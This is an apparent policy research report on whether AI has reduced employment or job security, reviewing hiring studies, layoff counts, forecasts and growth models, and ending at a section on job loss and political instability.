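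Researchers found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

An employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations is compatible with steady graduate unemployment, because graduates who settle for worse jobs count as employed and Fairlie and Wu's sample excludes those who have gone back to university. The distinction matters for the security argument because widespread underemployment among young people is a different problem from widespread unemployment.

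### Firms that adopted AI

The studies above mostly rank occupations by what AI could do, without knowing which employers use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to identify those employers. They combined LinkedIn résumés with almost 200 million job advertisements from 281,111 American firms, and used a language model to find advertisements for people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up fewer than 4% of the firms but 16% of the employment.

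Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The fall was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure. They also found that adopters had not reacted unusually strongly to unexpected changes in interest rates before 2022.

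As in the payroll data, the cause was slower hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, and slightly fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as an 80% reduction, but that percentage is based on the average for all firms, about five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are much larger and made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so their reduction was probably closer to 25%.

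The fall began in the first three months of 2023, before most of the 10,433 firms had advertised for anyone to bring in AI, which is a problem for the AI explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers saw ChatGPT and stopped hiring for jobs they expected to automate, to avoid dismissing people later. The researchers cannot test this directly. If they are right, some of the lost jobs could come back, because managers may have expected too much of AI too soon.

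A second comparison handles timing better because it measures each firm from the date of its own first advertisement. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date, started to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is probably the best evidence so far that AI adoption itself reduces junior employment, but it is not conclusive, because a firm may adopt AI as part of a reorganisation that would have cut junior posts anyway.

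AI may reduce demand for junior workers even though it often helps beginners most. In one call centre that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices, but did nothing for the most skilled staff. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI takes over juniors' simplest tasks and makes them faster at the rest, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same work. It may also make them good enough to take on work that used to go to senior staff, which would increase demand for them.

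The job advertisements give some support to the pessimistic half of the model. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became rarer in advertisements for junior posts but not for senior ones. The statistical evidence for the junior decline is only moderate, however, and there was no sign of senior tasks moving into junior posts.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research reporting a fall in employment or hiring among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in Sweden. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a Danish study which found that AI adoption was not the main reason for the decline in early-career employment.

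### What a causal test would need

None of these economists claims to have proved that AI caused the decline. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the August version and write that they cannot yet say definitively whether it did. To find out, researchers would need some employers to get AI and others not to, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes the ideal as differences in the use of AI tools across comparable occupations that come from outside causes.

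A large accounting company could test whether AI affects the hiring of young workers by giving AI to a randomly chosen half of its offices and recording whom each office hired over the next few years. Random selection would account for interest rates, remote work and education, because on average these would be the same in both halves. Comparisons between places that already use more or less AI are much weaker evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, but those states may differ from the rest in many other ways.

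Even if a company chose by lottery which half of its offices got AI, comparing the two halves could give the wrong answer if managers in the offices without AI expected to get it soon and stopped hiring too. Hiring would then look similar in both halves, although AI had reduced it in both. To prevent this, the company would have to convince managers in the second group that they would not get the tools for several years.

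The experiment would also reveal little about the country as a whole, because juniors turned away by one firm may find work at another. To follow them, researchers would need frequent records of everyone's employment, age and occupation from every employer, not just the clients of one payroll company. They could then see whether a graduate who wasn't hired by a bank that uses AI found similar work elsewhere or had to settle for something worse.

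## Has AI reduced employment overall or made jobs less secure?

If AI has reduced total employment in the United States, the effect is too small to see in the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), released on 4 December, puts unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Payrolls were almost unchanged, falling by 6,000 after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Among graduates aged 25 and over, who do much of the work that AI is best at, unemployment fell from 2.9% to 2.4%.

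Unemployment fell even though fewer people had jobs. In the bureau's household survey, the number of unemployed people fell by about 910,000 over the year, and the number of employed people fell by about 120,000. The labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) therefore shrank by about a million, and its share of the population aged 16 and over fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If that share had stayed the same and the extra people in the labour force had all been looking for work, the unemployment rate would now be about 5.1%.

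AI is probably not the main reason for the drop. The share has hardly changed since January, so nearly all of the drop happened within about two months, and AI has spread more gradually than that. The bureau's separate survey of employers also shows payrolls growing by roughly 800,000 over much the same period, so it isn't clear that employment fell.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations

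National employment totals combine the jobs AI removes with the jobs it creates. *AI and the Labor Market*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cites an estimate that the AI boom produced more than 110,000 construction jobs in 2024. To isolate AI's effect on the work it can do, researchers usually compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI.

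Studies comparing workers more and less exposed to AI have found little difference in how their unemployment rates have changed. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose work scored zero for exposure, and found no statistically significant change in the gap between their unemployment rates. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly repeats a similar analysis. Its June 2026 update, quoted by the America First Policy Institute, used data up to May and found no clear evidence of disruption from AI. People were not changing occupations unusually fast, and the mix of occupations among the unemployed showed no unusual shift towards exposed work.

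In *All Quiet on the AI Front*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, measured workers' exposure to AI in several ways. Most measures showed no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but two showed a relative rise of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Exposed workers were also no more likely than others to leave the labour force or switch occupations.

All of these studies rely on the same monthly household survey and share any gaps in its data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

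A large effect of AI on unemployment would show up in such data, but a small one might not. The most exposed fifth of the labour force is about 34 million people. A rise of 0.2 to 0.3 points in their unemployment rate would put roughly 70,000 to 100,000 more people out of work, but it would raise the national rate by only about 0.05 points, and the bureau rounds that rate to the nearest tenth. A comparison between occupations might detect an effect of this size, but could miss it with the wrong measure of exposure. If AI had left one in twenty of those 34 million people unemployed, the national rate would be about one point higher and the gap in unemployment rates between exposed and unexposed workers would have grown by about five points, but nothing close to that has happened.

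The survey is much less reliable for single occupations. A survey of 100,000 people, about the size of this one, would include only about 110 workers from an occupation of 300,000. If that occupation's unemployment rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the survey would count about three more unemployed people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The America First Policy Institute also criticizes the sample size and adds that fewer people answer the surveys each year. "No effect on unemployment" is therefore a sound conclusion about exposed workers as a group, but weak evidence about a single occupation such as translation.

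Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job markets, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded. The researchers estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. They think firms hired less rather than laying people off, and that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

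The 1.5 million figure is only right if the old rate of growth would have continued. The same study has a firmer number, a net loss of roughly 700,000 white-collar jobs between April 2023 and the time of the study. Other kinds of work grew by 4.4 million jobs in those years, which may be why the white-collar decline has not pushed up unemployment.

Unemployment insurance claims in California give a more direct record of layoffs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, sort these claims by the AI exposure of the claimant's occupation. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers up to May 2026. But claims from graduates in highly exposed occupations rose after the release of ChatGPT and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure hardly changed. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco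 Bay Area and were especially high in technology and professional services.

This is some of the better evidence that AI may be displacing established workers as well as keeping beginners out, because people generally need a record of past earnings to claim unemployment benefits. But the end of the pandemic hiring boom is an obvious alternative explanation, since it would also produce more claims from graduates, in the Bay Area, and in exposed occupations. The problem also isn't clearly getting worse. In the September update, the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by about 4% on one measure of exposure and 9% on another.

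Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews a selection of recent studies and says that the evidence on AI's present effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. It does seem too early to attribute the weakness in white-collar hiring to AI, though the weakness itself is fairly well established.

### What firms report

Another approach is to compare employment at firms that have adopted generative AI with employment at firms that have not. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark, where researchers can link information on AI use to detailed records of workers and firms. The America First Policy Institute quotes their March 2026 paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, as saying that the estimates are precise enough to "rule out even modest changes". This is a stronger result than most of the American ones. A study with a small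 sample can miss a modest effect, but Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected one.

SIEPR describes Danish research which found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict job protection probably doesn't explain the steady employment. The comparison could still miss an effect if firms without AI had also held back on hiring because they anticipated AI.

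The evidence from Britain is less reassuring. SIEPR cites a December 2025 paper by Klein Teeselink among the studies that found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs, starting in 2022. As in the American data, this early start raises doubt about AI's role.

Some American data link AI to job growth. Economists at Ramp, a company that manages business spending, studied more than 21,000 firms and found that total employment grew by about 10% in the two years after a firm adopted AI. At the firms that spent most on AI, entry-level employment grew by 12%. The America First Policy Institute concludes from this and similar findings that any effect of AI on total employment has probably been positive. But a firm that is winning new customers will often hire people and buy software in the same year, and it would have grown without the software. The institute concedes that the Ramp study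 cannot rule this out. Ramp's customers also include unusually many technology firms.

Most executives say AI has not yet changed how many people they employ. SIEPR reports that about 20% of firms in a national Census Bureau survey use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and as many of those report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

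Executives do expect this to change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. If the executives' figure were right and applied to all US workers, AI would remove a little over 1.1 million jobs in three years, or about 32,000 a month, which is roughly half the rate at which the country has lately been adding jobs. That would noticeably slow job growth, but it would be far less severe than the collapse some AI company leaders predict.

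Executives may be poor judges of how AI has affected employment at their companies. Few have tried to measure it, and a manager who leaves a post empty for several reasons, including AI, may not think of the vacancy as an effect of AI.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The figures that appear most often in the news come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts American employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. From January to November 2026, it counted 692,510 cuts for all causes (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers cited AI for 142,393 of them, about 21% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). In May, the monthly AI count reached its highest level since Challenger began keeping it in 2023 (IANS, *AI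 becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026*, 2026).

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts more than quadrupled in a year, partly because other cuts became less common. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, and more than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of the total.

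The monthly figures also vary far too much to track a technology that spreads gradually. A few large announcements can determine a month's total, and one company was probably behind much of the sixteenfold rise from October to November. Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, naming AI among the reasons. Blumenfeld reports 16,807 cuts by consumer-products companies in November and 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. If Challenger put the company's cuts under AI, most of November's count comes from a plan that runs for four more years. Some of those jobs may never be cut, since companies do not always carry out the cuts they announce.

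Companies have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs. Investors would rather hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people or that its sales are weak. SIEPR notes that some layoffs seem to correct for over-hiring in the pandemic, and that others free up cash to spend on AI. AI did lead to the second kind of layoff, but because companies wanted money to invest in it, not because software had been shown to do the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. An economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that mass replacement of workers by AI does not appear in the labour data.

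Other companies probably understate AI's role in job cuts. A firm worried about its reputation can call a layoff caused by AI "restructuring". Senator Warner's private conversations with chief executives also suggest that companies understate AI's role. More importantly, a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, so Challenger's count misses those lost jobs. According to SIEPR, human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, which fits the evidence on young workers.

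Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bill that would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. This would reveal some cases that companies now don't disclose, but it would still rely on employers to report their own motives. At the Senate hearing on the bill, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. That would be more useful because researchers could see how hiring and wages changed at firms that use AI without relying on employers' explanations.

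Even if AI caused all 142,393 of the job cuts attributed to it, they would affect fewer than one in a thousand employed Americans. If all of those people had lost their jobs and none had found another, the national unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher, a change that would hardly show in the household survey. The Challenger count therefore does not contradict the studies that find no effect on unemployment.

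### How secure are jobs now?

American workers seem less likely to lose their jobs than they were a year ago. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.9 million people who had been unemployed for less than five weeks, about 620,000 fewer than a year earlier. This is a rough measure of recent job loss, because it includes people who resigned or had just started looking for work, but departures also became less common in ADP payroll records.

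Finding a new job looks harder. Although the national unemployment rate was only 4%, 1.9 million Americans had been unemployed for at least 27 weeks, 28% of all the unemployed. That share is high partly because the long-term unemployed become a larger fraction of the total whenever fewer people lose their jobs. A further 4.5 million people were working part-time because they could not get full-time hours, and 5.5 million outside the labour force said they wanted a job.

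When employers lay off few people and hire few, workers who already have jobs are fairly secure. The risk falls on people who need a job, such as a graduate looking for a first one or a 50-year-old whose employer closes. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as most of the evidence suggests, it will make jobs less secure well before layoffs rise. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce investment group in Indianapolis, told the Senate hearing that the greatest long-term risk was disruption of the career paths on which workers gain experience, rather than widespread unemployment.

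The America First Policy Institute cites two polls showing that most Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% feared that AI would cause permanent job loss, and in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% thought it would reduce job opportunities. Young people were the most pessimistic. Both polls asked about jobs in general, and a nurse can expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs and still feel secure in her own. The employees Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were much less pessimistic, and on average expected AI to increase employment slightly. The polls are therefore good evidence of public concern, which matters to politicians, but weak evidence of how insecure people feel at work.

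### What losing a job costs

Long-serving workers who lose their jobs usually lose more from lower pay in later years than from the time they spend looking for work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with one employer. They compared workers who left firms that were making deep cuts with similar workers who kept their jobs. Several years later, the displaced workers were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Their pay had begun to fall behind before they left.

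The losses were large even among those who found work at similar firms. One likely reason is that people who stay at a firm for years learn things that are useful only there, such as how its machines behave or which customers pay late. Their pay may also have risen above what other firms would offer a newcomer.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men laid off when unemployment was high lost more earnings. They used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs, and added up their lost earnings over the next 20 years, giving less weight to later years. The average loss was equal to 1.4 years of the man's previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

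At November's average pay and hours, a private-sector employee in the United States earns about $68,000 a year. At that income, 1.4 years of earnings is about $95,000 and 2.8 years is about $191,000.

With unemployment at 4%, the lower figure seems to apply to people who lose their jobs to AI today, but it may be too low for some of them. Jacobson and his co-authors found that losses varied with the state of the local job market and the worker's industry. A programmer in San Francisco whose skills have lost value everywhere at once may face conditions close to a recession even if the rest of the country is doing well. Both studies followed people with established jobs, so they provide little evidence about graduates whom firms never hired.

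If the historical pattern holds, the harm from AI layoffs would also grow faster than the number of layoffs. Suppose 100,000 long-serving workers lose their jobs while unemployment is low. Each would lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of pay, for a total of 140,000 years. If AI displaced a million such workers and helped push unemployment above 8%, each would lose 2.8 years of pay. The total would be 2.8 million years, twenty times as much for ten times as many layoffs.

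## How much job loss is forecast, and on what assumptions?

Forecasts of job loss from AI range from less than 1% of employment to unemployment on the scale of the 1930s. At the low end, the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect employment to fall by 0.7% over three years. At the high end, Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Unemployment at that rate would put 17 to 34 million people out of work in today's American labour force of about 172 million.

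Amodei has since become less definite. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios, he wrote that AI would "disrupt" half of these jobs over the same period. This is a weaker claim, because AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it. By May he was suggesting that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). But to keep everyone busy, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the work. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the simple formula for employment given earlier implies that about two-thirds of the jobs would disappear. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

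In March 2026, Senator Warner offered to bet anyone in a Washington audience that unemployment among recent graduates, then 5.6%, would reach 30 or 35% within two years (Munis, 2026, *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years*). Four months earlier, he had forecast 25%. The rate would have to rise by about one percentage point a month to reach 30% in time, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise up to August.

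Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, cited unnamed "estimates" of 12 million unemployed in 2030 or a couple of years later, at an event recorded in Brookings' *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). He added that nobody knew whether this would happen. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November. A total of 12 million would be about 7% of the labour force, and unemployment was higher than that for several years after the 2008 financial crisis. If Kelly meant 12 million more than now, the rate would be about 11%.

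The best-known institutional forecast is the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which projected that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million would appear. According to *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (2025), the forecast draws on the forum's 2024 survey and employment estimates from the International Labour Organization. Both figures include the effects of demographic and economic change as well as technology, so the 92 million is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI alone.

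Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, modelled the American economy to 2035 for the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. In their base case, automation removes demand for about 36 million jobs and growth adds more than 40 million. About 11 million people would have to change occupation, and only one worker in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

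Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimated in October 2026 that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Briggs and a colleague put displacement at 6–7% in August 2025, within a range of 3–14%. Both estimates assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so the higher figure doesn't come from expecting a larger productivity gain. In June Briggs said these workers, about 15 million over a decade, would be "reallocated to new positions", but by October he called them "displaced".

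| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, 10–20% unemployment | May 2025 | 2026–2030 | Personal judgement | Unemployment is 4.0%, with over three years left |
| Warner: 30–35% unemployment among recent graduates | March 2026 | March 2028 | Personal judgement | No significant rise by August |
| Kelly: 12 million unemployed | March 2026 | 2030 or soon after | Unnamed estimates | 6.9 million unemployed |
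| World Economic Forum: 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created worldwide | January 2025 | 2030 | Employer survey and employment data | Hard to check, because it covers all causes |
| McKinsey: demand for 36 million jobs lost and over 40 million gained | September 2026 | 2035 | Model | Too early to check |
| Goldman Sachs: up to 9% of workers displaced | October 2026 | About ten years | Model | Too early to check |

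### Three views of the future of work

Tawil sorts the debate into three camps: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. They assume that AI will be able to do most tasks in most white-collar professions, that employers will then lay off many people, and that new jobs will not make up for the losses.

Their best evidence is about what AI can do. OpenAI's GDPval test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. In March 2026 expert judges compared GPT-5.4's work with human work on 220 of them, and preferred the model's work or called it a tie 83% of the time. There is much less evidence for the other two assumptions.

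The more patient forecasters expect AI to take several decades to change the labour market. They assume it will keep failing at long and complex work, make too many mistakes for people to trust it unsupervised, and spread slowly because companies have to reorganise around it. Tawil cites Scale AI's Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that take a person several days. In March 2026 the best model matched the human standard on 4.17% of them.

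The two tests' results probably differ so much because GDPval sets defined pieces of work, while an early mistake in a project lasting several days can spoil all the later work. Most jobs include both kinds of work. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, so the 4% is a weak guide to what AI can do now. The argument that adoption will be slow has held up better. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, and even if a model is right 99% of the time, a person may still have to check all its work.

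Optimists expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. Workers would spend more time on what AI can't do, cheaper services would leave customers with more money for other things, and AI would make new businesses possible. Tawil cites Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. In a recent experiment, start-ups randomly chosen for AI training earned 1.9 times the revenue of the others. However, the Finnish machines could not do office work, and the experiment measured revenue rather than jobs. A small company that earns more with AI may be taking customers from a larger one that employs more people.

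### Why the forecasts differ so much

A forecast of job loss depends on assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do, how much of that work firms will give it, how often it will replace people rather than help them, and how much new work will appear. Small differences in these assumptions compound into large differences in the forecast.

Suppose two economists agree that AI will soon be able to do 60% of all work. The first thinks firms will use it for 80% of that work, that it will replace people in 70% of those uses, and that new tasks will make up for a quarter of the loss. She forecasts that about 25% of work will disappear (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75). The second thinks firms will use it for 30% of that work, that it will replace people in 40% of those uses, and that new tasks will make up for three-quarters of the loss. He expects less than 2% of work to disappear.

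In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts how fast AI would progress and what would happen to the economy at a given rate of progress. Most of the disagreement about the long run came from the second question. An economist may therefore be convinced that AI will soon outperform people at most tasks and still expect modest job losses.

### Growth models

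Economists' models of growth differ even more widely. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's contribution to productivity with a simple formula:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu assumed that over ten years firms would profitably use AI for about 5% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and would save about 15% of the cost of those tasks. These assumptions imply a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If AI takes over so few tasks, it cannot directly displace many people.

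The estimate depends almost entirely on the two inputs. Karger and colleagues cite work by Aghion and Bunel, also from 2024, that started from Eloundou and colleagues' task ratings but made different assumptions about adoption and about which tasks firms could profitably automate. Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure.

Acemoglu used low inputs because he thought most exposed tasks were of little value, or that AI could not yet do them reliably. The second reason has become much weaker. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by April 2026 models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability. Acemoglu's doubts about how quickly firms would adopt AI have held up better, since world growth averaged 2.9% a year from 2023 to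 2025, compared with 3.2% in the 2010s.

Anton Korinek's models assume the opposite, that AI will eventually be able to do all work. As long as some tasks still need people, automating the others can raise wages, because human labour becomes scarce as the economy grows. Once machines can do every task, labour is no longer scarce, and a worker's pay falls towards the cost of a machine that can do the same work. In one version, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses as a scenario, wages collapse while the economy grows by 18% a year.

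Pascual Restrepo reaches a less bleak result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some other work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, which could be above or below today's pay. But the economy keeps growing as computing power expands, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

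Neither model predicts mass unemployment in the ordinary sense, because in both, wages fall until employers are willing to hire everyone who wants to work. A person might still have a job that pays too little to live on. The models also describe where an economy would end up, so they offer little help in predicting the next five years.

### What economists and forecasters expect

The survey by Karger and colleagues is probably the best guide to expert opinion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

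Even in that scenario, the median economist forecast an unemployment rate of 6% in both 2030 and 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), far below Amodei's 10–20%. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who give up looking for work, so it could stay almost normal while a country lost many jobs. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. Combining the two forecasts for 2030 gives roughly 12 million fewer people in work than if both rates had stayed at their 2025 levels.

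The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports that the economists attributed about half of the decline by 2050 to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that participation would fall to 59.2% by 2050 even with slow AI progress. The economists were also very unsure. Under rapid progress, their range for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

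### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

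Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that median predictions for 2025 came close on most tests of AI ability. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasts of when all human work will be automated are much less reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys of AI researchers taken a year apart. The median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the surveys. In the later survey, the researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 69 years before their date for full automation. Adoption might take that long, but rewording such questions can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

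Forecasts of little effect on jobs have been right so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while, and it has. By November 2026, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week, the lowest on record, although many people had feared a wave of AI layoffs early that year. Chief financial officers had expected AI to eliminate only 0.4% of jobs in 2026, or about 502,000. Their forecast is hard to check because nobody can count the jobs that firms chose not to fill.

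People who expected rapid progress in AI were right about the technology, but those who also expected it to cause mass unemployment quickly have been wrong so far. They may only be wrong about the timing. Even ordinary job forecasts are often wrong. Economists expected American employers to add more than 90,000 jobs in November 2026, but payrolls fell by 6,000.

### How fast the losses would come

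The same number of lost jobs can do very different amounts of damage depending on how quickly they disappear. Public order probably depends more on how many people are out of work at once than on the total over a decade, and a slow change gives governments time to respond. A simple calculation gives the effect on unemployment:

extra unemployment rate = workers displaced per month × months each spends out of work ÷ labour force

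The table applies this to Briggs's 15 million workers. For comparison, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 for all reasons.

| Time over which AI displaces 15 million workers | Displaced per month | Extra unemployment if each is out of work for 6 months | If each is out of work for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 125,000 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 250,000 | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
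| 2 years | 625,000 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

The losses would add about 8% to normal layoffs if spread over ten years, and most people outside the affected occupations might hardly notice. Over two years, they could double the current unemployment rate. Finding a new job also takes longer when many others are looking, so the fastest case could be worse than the table shows.

History suggests that job losses would be concentrated in recessions. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, but fell sharply in recessions and didn't recover. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Companies seem to put off automating until they need to cut costs, so today's low layoffs are only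 weak evidence that AI will displace few people.

Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027 and expects AI to have larger effects after that year. Macroeconomists surveyed for the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School most often expected the next recession in 2029 or later, and thought its most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). That timing would be difficult for workers, because firms would be short of money when they still had several years' worth of automation they could carry out, and existing AI models would remain available.

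In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is fairly confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, and thinks the whole change will take years and probably decades. But he expects some occupations to change very quickly once they are affected, with falling pay and costly moves for the people in them. National unemployment could then stay low while, say, most customer-service workers in one city lost their jobs within a year.

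## Can job loss lead to political instability or violence?

People who call AI job loss a security risk usually worry that workers who lose their jobs or cannot find one will feel cheated and turn to radical parties or protest movements, and that some will end up rioting or attacking people. Secretary of State Marco Rubio seems to have had a similar concern when he warned of destabilised societies. There is good evidence that job loss changes how people vote, but weaker evidence that it leads to violence, and much depends on what a government does for people without work.

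Many people who lose their jobs become less politically active. In the early 1930s, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose one large factory had closed. The villagers had more free time, but they borrowed fewer library books and took less part in clubs and politics. Unemployment had made most of them apathetic rather than rebellious.

### How job loss changes votes

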